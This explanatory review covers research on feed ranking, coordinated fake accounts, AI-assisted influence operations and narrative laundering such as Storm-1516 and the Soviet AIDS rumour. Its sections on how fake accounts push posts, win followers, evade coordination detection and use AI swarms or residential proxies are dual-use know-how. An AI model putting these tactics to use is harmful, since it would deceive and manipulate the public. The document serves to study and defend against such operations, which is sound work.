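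Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people keep following the accounts they discover in the ranked feed. Suppose a woman switches from the chronological feed to the ranked one in July, sees a post by an activist she has never heard of, and follows the account. When she returns to the chronological feed in September, the activist's posts appear there too. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may already follow many such accounts, so switching it off removes less of its influence than one might expect.

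The data on followed accounts support this. Among people who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, about 12 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with about 8 percent of those who stayed. The increase in activist accounts followed consisted entirely of conservative activists. In a smaller group who ran the extension again, the chronological feeds of those who had switched contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed. Turning the ranking off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

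The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the people who had chosen each feed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but these people may also have wanted more control or differed in other ways that the survey missed. To separate the explanations, researchers could switch people to the ranked feed, let them follow new accounts, then switch them back and remove those accounts for a random half.

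### The dispute over the 2020 Meta experiment

The follow mechanism matters for interpreting an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move some consenting users from the default ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. After three months, the researchers found no significant effect on political knowledge, affective polarisation or how far apart people were on issues.

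The experiment only switched ranking off for people who had already been using it, so it may not support the conclusion some readers drew, that ranking has little political influence. The half of the X experiment that found no effect had the same limitation. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists other reasons for caution, including the short duration. Participants' friends also still used ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends shared. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the collaboration, as saying that Meta's role in setting the agenda reduced the researchers' independence. Wagner also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

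A more specific dispute is over the experiment's baseline. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranked feed around the election, some meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, though they acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. In a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

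The emergency changes might explain almost half of the difference between the two feeds. The experiment found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological share is set at 100, the ranked share was about 59. Reversing a 24 percent fall would raise it to about 78, which is still lower than in the chronological feed. This calculation probably overstates the effect of the changes, because it treats them as if they covered the whole experiment, which began almost six weeks before election day. The two datasets also define untrustworthy sources differently, so this is only a rough estimate.

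The dispute therefore weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, but it doesn't show that ordinary ranking increased that exposure. Bagchi and colleagues conclude more narrowly that a company can reduce such exposure through ranking. Outsiders still don't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

Researchers also need to measure anger and unreliability separately. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less uncivil content than the ranked feed but more content from untrustworthy sources. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one might therefore make conversations calmer but expose people to more falsehoods.

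#### Removing the sources themselves

In another part of the 2020 project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) changed exposure more directly by showing participants about 70 percent less content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Over several months, this had no measurable effect on a wide range of outcomes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. Data on all active US adults showed that the average user saw relatively little of it and that exposure was highly concentrated.

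These results date from when Facebook was more heavily moderated than it is now. The University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. The researchers acknowledge that their intervention is no longer possible there and that exposure to untrustworthy content could increase considerably. Meta's replacement, Community Notes, reduces resharing once a note appears, but notes typically arrive after a post has gone viral.

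Iyer also describes a 2020 experiment that removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Many people would see the water story through such posts after the father shared it. Users without reshares saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but their beliefs and political attitudes did not measurably change. They also knew less about the news, which is a drawback for any platform considering limits on resharing to slow false stories.

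### Moving only the hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change than replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one, which changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, their browser extension intercepted X's feed as the page loaded, used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and moved those posts up or down. It left X's ranking otherwise in place.

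The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign and involved 1,256 people. According to Northeastern University, participants who saw more of the hostile posts felt about two points colder towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer. The researchers reordered posts without removing any, and one researcher said that participants could not notice the reordering.

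In the X experiment of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues replaced the whole feed, so users saw more entertainment and fewer news organisations as well as more activists. Seven weeks of ranking had no detectable effect on affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues isolated the hostile political posts and did find an effect. Such posts can therefore change how people feel about their opponents even if switching on the whole ranking system does not detectably do so. Ten days is too short to tell whether the change lasts.

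Platforms may be able to rank hostile posts lower without losing much engagement. Milli and colleagues report that doing so did not reduce how much users liked and shared posts.

### What test accounts found on TikTok

TikTok has not published a formula like X's, so outsiders often study it with sockpuppets, which are test accounts programmed to behave like people with particular interests. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 of them in September 2025 and January 2026. Most of the accounts took one side on flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics. The researchers used cooking as a neutral comparison.

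Each account spent a day searching for its topic and watching videos that matched its views. It then spent 9 or 15 days on the For You page, where a language model checked each video's description and audio transcript for a match with the account's interests. If the video matched, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise it moved on. Together, the accounts encountered more than 80,000 different videos.

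TikTok adapted less strongly to an interest in a polarising topic than to an interest in cooking, except when the topic was US politics. Accounts interested in climate change or vaccines received a growing share of neutral videos. TikTok reinforced an interest in US politics much more strongly, and its recommendations drifted towards videos opposing right-wing politics. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain this drift.

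Earlier audits had found the opposite political tendency. Pecher and colleagues cite one from the 2024 US election in which TikTok moved accounts towards right-leaning videos even when the researchers had first trained them on left-leaning ones. TikTok may have changed its software, creators may have been posting different videos, or the test accounts may have behaved differently. The published results don't show which of these explains the difference.

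This makes TikTok audits hard to repeat. Pecher and colleagues have published their analysis code and offer anonymised data to other researchers, so others can check their calculations. But nobody outside TikTok can rerun the recommendation system of September 2025 with the videos available that month. Bagchi and colleagues make a similar point about Facebook, which does not have to register changes to its feed even when researchers register an experiment in advance.

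The audit's 80,000 videos can also make its results look more precise than they are. It mostly used four accounts for each combination of topic, view and type of behaviour, and each recommendation depended partly on what the account had watched before, so the videos were not independent tests. A program that likes every matching video also behaves differently from most users. The results show how TikTok treated these accounts in two particular months, but they can't support a general claim that TikTok pushes people to the left or to the right.

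### Time on social media and belief in false claims

*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heavy social media users are worse at telling true claims from false ones, as they might be if feeds persuade many people of false stories. The researchers surveyed one group of Americans five times around the 2020 election and another group seven times during the COVID-19 pandemic, from December 2020 to June 2021. YouGov supplied tracking data on the websites and apps that participants used, with usable records for 624 people in the election group and 1,010 in the pandemic group.

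Before each survey, the researchers chose true and false claims from stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media. They then scored each person on how well they could tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, and the average was about 0.75. Because they surveyed the same people repeatedly, they could check whether someone did worse after a period of heavier use, as well as whether heavy users did worse than light users.

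The researchers found no statistically significant decline on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram. People who said they used YouTube more did very slightly better in both groups, as did people in the pandemic group who said they used Twitter more. These advantages disappeared when the researchers used the tracking data. People who called a platform their most important news source did not show a decline either.

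The study is good evidence against a large, general effect of time spent on these platforms. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because the tracking data did not show which posts people saw or why they saw them. It also used claims that had already spread widely, so it could miss a forged report about one city's water that misled several thousand voters there. Li and colleagues say that effects might be concentrated in small groups or on less moderated platforms.

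Li and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which people who left Facebook knew less about current events but became somewhat better at telling true claims from false ones. They believed three false claims a little less. The experiment removed everything on Facebook, including posts from friends, so it can't show whether ranking was responsible.

### What an operator could use

None of these studies measures how well an influence operation exploits a feed. The activists whom people followed in the X experiment were not necessarily part of any operation, and Milli and colleagues did not look for fake accounts. To measure exploitation, researchers would need to trace an identified operation's posts, as some have tried to do with Storm-1516, and find out how much of the posts' exposure came from the operation's own efforts.

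Still, the results suggest how an operator might best spend a limited budget. Angry political posts have an advantage in X's ranked feed compared with a chronological one, but one successful post may matter less than the followers it brings. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the follow mechanism, a platform that detects fake likes and stops recommending an account will not undo all of the damage, because existing followers may continue to see its posts. The platform would have to remove the account or tell its followers what it was.

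The experiments also give reason to doubt that extra reach easily changes what people think. Large reductions in exposure to untrustworthy sources had no measurable effect on attitudes in 2020, and seven weeks of a whole feed on X produced only small shifts in 2023. An operation usually supplies only a tiny part of what anyone sees. It might do better with a narrow audience or a question people have not yet formed a view on, such as whether their tap water is safe.

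An incidental result of the TikTok audit was that TikTok banned none of its 68 accounts, even though they had invented identities, used AI to decide what to like, and connected through proxy servers in the United States. The accounts posted nothing and did not try to promote the same videos, so they were much less conspicuous than accounts in a manipulation campaign would be. Researchers would have to make such accounts act together to find out whether forty of them could raise a chosen video in other people's feeds.

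## Fake accounts working together

Researchers seldom run coordinated fake accounts on live platforms, because doing so would expose real people to whatever the accounts promoted. Most of what they know comes from simulations and from records of networks that platforms have removed. In the simulations, fake accounts do serious damage once enough real people follow them, but most of the networks in the records drew very little attention.

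### How forty accounts push one post

Five minutes after the forged water report is posted, the ranking formula has almost no engagement data to use. The operator therefore has the forty accounts like, reply to and repost the report as soon as it appears, hoping the platform will start showing it to strangers. The tactic fails if the platform recognises the accounts and ignores their reactions.

The accounts can also repeat the claim in posts of their own. A resident who sees it five times in one evening, under five different names, may conclude that people all over the city are worried. *Detecting FIMI*, a paper on tools for spotting foreign information manipulation, describes how automated accounts hijack trending topics and create a false impression of grassroots support, a practice researchers call astroturfing.

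New accounts look less empty if they talk to one another. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a planning document that a group of operators wrote with ChatGPT's help. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. The document recommended giving Facebook accounts believable daily lives, then having them interact with each other to push a message while keeping the engagement natural-looking.

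Winning real followers takes longer, but the 2023 X experiment suggested that they may stay. A fake account's next post can then reach these followers without help from the other thirty-nine accounts, and any reactions from the followers are genuine.

### The SimSoM model

*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares several of these tactics in a simulated social network called SimSoM. The researchers built the network from Twitter data for June 2017, keeping 10,006 accounts that had shared at least ten links to news sources, including at least one low-quality source. Each account follows about 180 others, and the network has a liberal cluster and a conservative one. The researchers had left out likely automated accounts, so they added about 500 fake ones, equal to 5 percent of the number of real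 accounts, based on a rough estimate of how common bots were on Twitter.

Attention in the model is limited, because each feed holds only the 15 most recent messages. When an account's turn comes, it either posts something new or reshares a message from its feed, with equal probability. The chance that it picks message m is

P(m) = aₘeₘrₘ / Σⱼ aⱼeⱼrⱼ

Here a is the message's appeal, between 0 and 1, e is its engagement, the number of times that accounts the user follows have shared it, and r is its recency, which falls as the message ages. The denominator adds up the same product for every message in the feed, so a larger product for one message lowers the fraction for the other 14.

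Suppose a resident's feed contains the water story and 14 ordinary messages of the same age, each with an appeal of about 0.17, the average for a real user's message in SimSoM. If the water story is equally appealing, and each message was shared by one account the resident follows, the story has a 1 in 15 chance, or about 7 percent, of being the one the resident passes on. If four fake accounts that the resident follows have shared it, the chance rises to 4/18, or 22 percent. If the operator also makes the story as appealing as the model allows, the chance is 24/38, or 63 percent.

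Each message also has a quality score, which represents properties such as accuracy and does not affect what users reshare. Messages written by real users average about 0.9 out of 1, and those from fake accounts always score 0. Truong and colleagues measured the average quality of the messages in real users' feeds and compared it with the average in the same network without fake accounts. They varied three tactics. Infiltration is the probability that a real user follows any given fake account. In flooding, fake accounts share a message many times so that it looks popular, and in deception, they give their messages the maximum appeal.

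| Tactic | Chance of following each fake account | Average quality, as a share of the level without fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration alone | 10% | Less than 50% |
| Flooding (64 times) | 1% | Less than 70% |
| Deception (every message) | 1% | About 70% |
| Flooding and deception | 1% | Less than 70% |
| Infiltration and flooding | 10% | 40% |
| Infiltration and deception | 10% | 40% |
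| All three | 10% | 30% |

Infiltration does the most damage partly because, in the model, a share helps a message spread only among followers of the account that shared it. Forty accounts with no followers could therefore keep repeating the water story without any effect.

Truong and colleagues write that fake accounts can do great harm by persuading "only a small fraction" of the community to follow them. The 10 percent setting is harder to achieve than that phrase suggests. With about 500 fake accounts, a typical user follows 50 of them alongside 180 real ones, and each fake account has about 1,000 real followers. These followers all have to come from one community of 10,000 people, though 1,000 would not be many on a large platform. At the 1 percent setting, a typical user follows five fake accounts.

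If all accounts in the model post equally often, fake accounts supply a little over a fifth of the messages arriving in a typical feed at the 10 percent setting. That alone would lower average quality by about a fifth, but average quality falls by more than half. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from real users resharing the messages, since each low-quality message they reshare takes a place in someone else's feed.

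#### Whom to target, and what the model leaves out

In SimSoM, at the 10 percent setting, fake accounts did less harm when they won over accounts with many followers than when they attracted followers at random. The popular accounts' feeds filled up with low-quality messages that competed with one another, and most other users saw fewer of them. Concentrating on liberals or on conservatives also reduced the overall harm, for much the same reason.

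This result depends on measuring harm across the whole community. The operator in the water story cares about one city before one vote, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the group under attack is worse off even when the average improves. The result also depends on many people following the fake accounts. Using an earlier version of the model, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) found in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* that targeting influential users did slightly more harm than targeting users at random when the fake accounts had few followers, although the difference nearly vanished when users posted more new messages of their own.

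SimSoM leaves out search, personalisation and posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. The last omission is serious, because about half of the posts Twitter considered showing users in 2023 came from such accounts. A recommendation system could show a fake account's post to people who have never heard of the account, or rank the post so low that no follower sees it. Users in the model never unfollow anyone, and they choose what to share by a fixed rule. The model also doesn't measure whether users believe what they see. Its percentages are better for comparing tactics than for predicting what forty accounts would achieve on X.

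In the simulation, roughly ten times as many accounts saw a message as reshared it. When reshares doubled, views rose by about 74 percent for messages from fake accounts and 47 percent for those from real users. A researcher who can see only reshares could therefore underestimate how many people a fake account has reached, and by a larger margin than for a real user with the same number of reshares.

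### Finding accounts that are too much alike

Schroeder and colleagues explain that investigators usually look for accounts whose activity is so similar that they are unlikely to be acting independently. One measure divides the number of links that both accounts shared by the number of different links that either account shared. If two accounts each share 20 links and 18 of them are the same, they have shared 20 + 20 − 18 = 22 different links, so their overlap is 18/22, or about 0.82. An overlap of 0 means they shared none of the same links, and 1 means they shared exactly the same ones.

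To judge whether 0.82 is suspicious, an investigator needs to know how much overlap to expect without coordination. If each account had picked its 20 links at random from 1,000 in circulation, the two would share fewer than one on average, and 18 would be practically impossible. But people who read the same sources tend to share the same links. If two residents who have never met both read a clean-water campaign's newsletter, and each independently shares 20 of its 25 links, they will have 16 links in common on average, an overlap of 16/24, or 0.67.

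Their shared enthusiasm could therefore set off a false alarm. An investigator can lower the risk by giving less weight to links that many people share, or by requiring more overlap, but a stricter rule will also miss some real networks. False alarms are harder to avoid on a large platform because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. 100,000 accounts form about five billion pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one pair in a million would still flag about 5,000 innocent pairs.

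Investigators therefore look for several kinds of similarity at once. In its June report, OpenAI used one such similarity to link two groups of X accounts, one that posted cartoons about US tariffs and another that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data. Accounts from both groups had quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. Every account that quoted the post looked fake, was created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, whereas a popular post might be quoted by many real people.

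Varied wording weakens one of these signals, copied text. A program could compare meanings instead, but it would then also match the father and his friends, who have heard the same rumour and are sincerely worried. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms keep looking for statistically unusual coordination without judging whether posts are true, but they acknowledge that bursts of genuine grassroots activity can look much the same. Because they don't expect detection to catch everything, they present it as a way to raise attackers' costs.

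#### A false alarm in October 2026

People can also infer too much about fake accounts from evidence that has little to do with them. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had stopped posting among supporters of Donald Trump, the German party AfD and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most widely shared posts drew 6.3 million views in total.

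The network analysis company Graphika checked the claims in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*. The most-cited chart showed a collapse in automated traffic from Yandex's network. Most of that traffic comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, so it stops when Yandex goes offline. On 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. The Sunday total in these communities had recently changed by as much as 38 percent from one week to the next.

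Graphika found no community named in the claims that had lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. Some of the accounts could still have been Russian, because a Russian operator need not depend on Yandex. But the finding removes the evidence used to call those communities fake in posts that drew several million views.

### Large networks with small audiences

In August 2026, X announced that it had found a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. According to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026), 200 of them had posted about US policy on AI and energy. Headlines focused on these accounts, which made up about 0.1% of the network. Their posts complained about electricity prices, strain on the power grid and the profits of data-centre companies.

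The figure of 200,000 accounts measures effort, which may have been small. At the average US price of $0.26 that the University of Cambridge team found, verifying that many accounts by text message would cost about $52,000 if every attempt succeeded. X said only that the 200 accounts were posting in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). TechSpot adds that many Americans already shared the fears the accounts were amplifying, which makes any effect hard to isolate. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* mentions thousands of followers, but followers may be fake or never see a given post.

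Reach is better documented for six networks that Twitter removed in 2022, because the company gave outside researchers the data. Three had links to China and three to Iran, and all targeted that year's US midterm elections. DiResta (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that they produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84 percent) received no likes. Real Americans continued to dominate the political conversations that the networks tried to enter.

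People can read a tweet without liking it, so some of the 84 percent may still have had readers. Engagement also varied widely between tweets. The most successful one drew 31,303 engagements, which suggests that a network can find an audience once even if almost all of its tweets fail. An operator may accept that failure rate if posting takes few resources.

Renée DiResta worked on the outside analysis of these networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 studies of removed networks and other influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Her article defends that kind of research against accusations of censorship, so she has a stake in showing its value. But her main point would reduce alarm about foreign operations. She argues that researchers need data from outside the platform's control to discover when a frightening number of accounts has achieved nothing.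 She also warns that although login records and internet addresses may convince a company that people are running a network from China, they don't always show who those people are or whether the government directs them.

In the most famous case, people rather than AI ran the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts in 2016. Eady and colleagues (2023), whom Schroeder and colleagues cite, found that one percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. If those users accounted for 70 percent of all views, the average user in that group saw about 230 times as much of the content as the average user outside it. Total views would therefore be a very misleading measure of how many Americans the agency reached.

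The result applies to Twitter, but the agency also used Facebook, where it advertised the two Houston protests. A study of average opinion could miss an effect on a small group. Still, the finding is a strong reason not to treat the agency's fame as evidence of its influence.

### What AI swarms could change

Schroeder and colleagues think the 2016 operation shows the limits of relying on people, who work slowly, cost money and can test only so many ideas. They expect AI swarms, whose accounts persist and adapt, to overcome those limits through five advances.

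One operator could direct thousands of fake accounts that adapt to their surroundings and periodically coordinate with each other. The software could map a city's online communities, work out what would win followers in each, and imitate each group's slang and habits. It could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work. Over months or years in a community, it could gradually change what people there regard as normal.

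If SimSoM is right, the second advance matters most, because gaining followers was the most damaging tactic in the model. A swarm could also help create a false consensus. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, often more than to evidence. In the water story, forty fake residents with different ages, jobs and ways of speaking could each mention the water in passing, and a reader might mistake their comments for forty independent observations.

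#### Capability

Much of the technology needed to run coordinated fake accounts already exists. Language models can hold a conversation in character, remember earlier exchanges, use software and work together. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, from October 2026, cites experiments in which small, freely available models on ordinary hardware cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voice of an invented person. Nobody has yet tested those models in a coordinated campaign outside the laboratory.

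Such experiments show that individual components work, but not that someone could combine them, keep thousands of accounts active on a platform that is trying to remove them, and attract real followers.

#### Simulation

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole campaigns on an artificial social platform with up to 100,000 agents. Language models play both the ordinary users, called civilians, and the operators who post for the campaign. A manager reviews progress and sends the operators instructions, but never appears on the platform. The campaign passes through ten phases, from reconnaissance to amplification and evaluation.

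The simulation follows each message from its creation to its possible effect. A post must become visible to a civilian, who must then encounter it. A language model evaluates the encounter, and a fixed rule determines whether it changes the civilian's score on a measure such as trust in a source. The researchers also run the simulation without operators and compare the final scores. They call the extra movement towards the campaign's goal "directional lift".

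The runs show that software can carry out and record a campaign of this size. Olejnik and colleagues chose the rule that turns an encounter into a change of opinion, so the runs can't show how persuasive the campaign would be in the real world, a limit the researchers acknowledge. The tool is more useful for testing how an outcome changes when the feed, the campaign or the audience changes, and for giving people who build detectors a complete record of a campaign to practise on.

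#### Observed use

The October paper finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Investigators have instead seen people using AI to do familiar work faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) concludes that networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022 to strengthen their existing tactics.

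The two Chinese operations in OpenAI's June report fit that description. The operators asked ChatGPT for batches of short comments, cartoons, edited photographs and work reports. One group also wanted code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, which would bring the operation a little closer to a swarm. But people still chose the subjects, wrote the prompts and reported to their superiors. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no engagement, and the company placed the activity in Category One, the lowest level of the Breakout Scale. In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had used AI-written posts and a fake "sovereignty" index to promote pro-Russian views, according to Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

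One of the Chinese operations targeted OpenAI, and the other criticised the data centres that the company depends on. This gave OpenAI reasons to publicise both, so its conclusion that they had failed to spread is more credible.

This evidence is incomplete because AI companies can monitor only the use of their own models, and operators can run freely available models on their own computers. OpenAI notes that Chinese planning documents favour this approach. A skilful swarm would also be harder to notice than the clumsy networks described in most reports. The absence of confirmed cases is good evidence that swarms are not yet common, but much weaker evidence that nobody is using one.

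AI can help an operation without making it autonomous. The October paper describes a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The increase in articles is a measure of the campaign's effort and doesn't show whether it influenced readers.

### What a real person can still supply

If a swarm of AI-run accounts can argue all day in forty different voices, an operator may see no reason to recruit people, and for some kinds of work that is probably correct. A recruit with 80 followers who comments on news stories adds little that an AI-run account could not. As AI improves, operators will probably need fewer people for routine posting.

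Other human contributions are harder to replace. The October paper predicts that operations combining people and AI will come before fully autonomous swarms. In these operations, people can contribute knowledge of the setting, credibility, access to platforms and strategic judgement. Some of these will keep their value better than others.

Residents know things that are useful to an operation, such as which district had brown water last spring and which councillor people already distrust. This knowledge may not stay scarce, because much of it is online, where software can find it. People probably keep a greater advantage in languages for which AI developers have little training data, including many African languages. The October paper suggests that this lack of data can weaken detection as well as propaganda, so an operation that hires local speakers might face poorly equipped defenders.

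Credibility, by contrast, often depends on relationships outside the platform. The father in the water story belongs to a group of parents who see him at the school gate. An AI-run account could join the same group under an invented name, but someone may eventually ask which class its child is in. The father can also film himself filling a glass from his own tap, which an operator can fake, or sit down with a reporter. He can also question the council at a public meeting, which an AI-run account cannot attend.

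An established audience may even become more valuable as AI improves. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if feeds fill up with AI-written posts, users and ranking systems may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Ordinary people and new swarms would then find it harder to be heard. Someone who already had a following would have an audience that a swarm's operator couldn't quickly build. This is a prediction, but it agrees with OpenAI's earlier finding that the popularity of the posting account mattered more than whether AI had written the post.

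Operators already use fake identities to approach real people. In one operation that OpenAI described in June, they posed as Chinese immigrants, students, mothers and investors living in the United States. They asked ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber, urging that a former Chinese police officer now living in the country speak about the failures of American policy. OpenAI said the tactic appeared to be new. The fake immigrants were meant to look like an audience, while the criticism was supposed to come from a real person. If the plan had worked, that person could have unwittingly spread the operators' message without receiving any money or instructions.

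Platform access is the easiest of the four to separate from the person. An operator who only needs a connection that looks like a household's can rent or hijack one as a residential proxy, without the owner posting anything. An operator who needs genuine accounts can give willing supporters AI-written text to post, as in cyborg propaganda. In both cases, the operator uses real people only for what software cannot easily imitate and uses AI for the rest.

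The objection therefore holds against recruiting a thousand people to do what a thousand fake accounts could do, but it is much weaker against recruiting a few people whom others already trust. SimSoM gives a rough idea of the difference in effort. In its most damaging setting, each fake account had to gain a thousand real followers from one community, and a popular local figure may already have them.

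## How planted stories pass to ordinary users

An operator can reach a popular local figure's followers without hiring the figure, by planting a story the figure will want to repeat. This is narrative laundering, which *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) divides into three steps adapted from models of money laundering. In placement, the operator puts an invented story online. In layering, intermediaries move it to sources that look more credible and to communities inclined to believe it. In integration, real people and credible sources repeat it without knowing where it came from.

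Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren direct the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University. Their report traces one story that went through these steps in about a week.

### A shopping trip that never happened

The story was that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier while the couple were in New York for his speech to the United Nations. On 30 September 2023, a YouTube account with no earlier posts uploaded a video of a woman who said she had been an intern at the shop. She claimed that Zelenska had got her fired and showed a receipt just long enough for viewers to take a screenshot.

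Layering began on 2 October, when NetAfrique, a French-language site based in Burkina Faso, reported the video. At least four more African sites ran versions within hours. The Nigerian site The Nation listed its version among its sponsored content, but anyone who followed a link from social media would not have seen that. The Economist's *The lies behind Olena Zelenska’s $1.1m Cartier haul* points out that the site shares its name with a well-known American magazine. On 4 and 5 October, more than three dozen Russian outlets repeated the story and cited The Nation as their source. Readers could now find about forty articles, all based on the same video.

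On X, an anonymous account called Woke Martin mentioned the story almost a dozen times on 3 October, always in replies to right-leaning accounts with large audiences. All 306 of Woke Martin's followers were empty accounts. One of the accounts it replied to, Lord Bebo, posted a thread about the story the next day and drew nearly 750,000 views. A post by another account, Megatron, got 10,000 reposts. In total, X users shared the story in English well over 20,000 times.

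Western media were already fact-checking the story by 5 October. Two days later, the Italian news site Open reported that the woman in the video was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg who had never worked for Cartier.

Linvill and Warren found only one outlet with an apparently American audience that ran the story as news. This was DC Weekly, a propaganda site with invented journalists that claimed to be a Washington newspaper more than 20 years old. The operators used it because they had not persuaded a credible American outlet to run the story. By mid-November 2023, DC Weekly had published over 40,000 articles, nearly all of them taken from other sites. From September it used a language model to rewrite Fox News articles, and the model's output sometimes included notes about its instructions at the bottom of the page.

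#### The operation behind it

Linvill and Warren connected the Cartier story to at least eleven others. Microsoft named the operation Storm-1516 and describes it as a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). Western officials believe Russian military intelligence backs it.

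The French defence secretariat, SGDSN, analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations from August 2023 to March 2025. In 45 of them, the operators first released the story through throwaway accounts. They passed at least half of the stories through foreign media, mostly in Africa and the Middle East, and SGDSN is highly confident that they paid these outlets. The operators also appear to have recruited amateur actors for more than half of the operations, to provide voices or play whistleblowers or extras.

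Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that counted more than 190 stories from the operation. In the first quarter of 2026, the operators produced them at twice the rate of a year earlier. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) reports that by September they were targeting Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

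### The Soviet AIDS rumour

The method is much older than social media. On 17 July 1983, the Indian newspaper Patriot, a known outlet for disinformation from the KGB, the Soviet security service, printed an anonymous letter on its front page. The writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist, claimed that the US military had created the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick in Maryland. On 30 October 1985, the Soviet weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta repeated the claim and cited Patriot in support, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023).

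The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* draws on KGB telegrams to Bulgarian state security. In September 1985, the KGB asked the Bulgarians to help spread the rumour and cited reports in the Indian press as evidence, although its own front had printed the letter. East German intelligence joined the campaign and called it "Denver". The better-known name, "Infektion", does not appear in the East German or Bulgarian files on it.

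Integration followed when publications outside Soviet control took up the story. In a memo quoted by the AIDS information site Spid.Center, the KGB told the Bulgarians that major Western papers, including Britain's Sunday Express, had done so "without our pushing". An intelligence service has reasons to exaggerate its success to an ally, but the rumour lasted. Linvill and Warren cite a 2006 study in which as many as a quarter of Black Americans believed that AIDS came from a US government laboratory. The KGB was not responsible for all of that belief, because other rumours about the US government and AIDS were already circulating in 1983. The KGB added the claim that the virus came from Fort Detrick. The Wilson Center's historians therefore suggest treating the name as a tracer, since a conspiracy theory that mentions Fort Detrick probably owes something to the KGB.

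The Cartier story spread the same way in days. A video and a few articles cost little to make, and the operators did not have to run a newspaper in India for years before planting the story.

### Willing but unwitting

The KGB and Storm-1516 both depended on people who wanted to repeat their stories. In her 2019 article, Starbird calls audiences "willing but unwitting collaborators", willing because they share a story for their own reasons. She argues that campaigners deliberately entangle their organised posts with spontaneous ones. If they only broadcast messages, investigators could find and counter them fairly easily.

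Starbird's laboratory came across disinformation campaigns while studying Black Lives Matter activism, conspiracy theories after crises and the war in Syria. At first she made the mistake she warns about and overlooked the campaigns' influence, because she was looking beneath them for things she thought were more important.

The same post can be both part of an influence operation and a genuine opinion. Three Americans might share the Cartier story for different reasons: one believes it, another has opposed aid to Ukraine for years and would have found another reason to complain that day, and the third wants to know whether anyone can confirm it. All three are sincere, and all three help the story spread. If a platform leaves their posts up, the invented claim keeps spreading, but deleting them removes sincere political speech.

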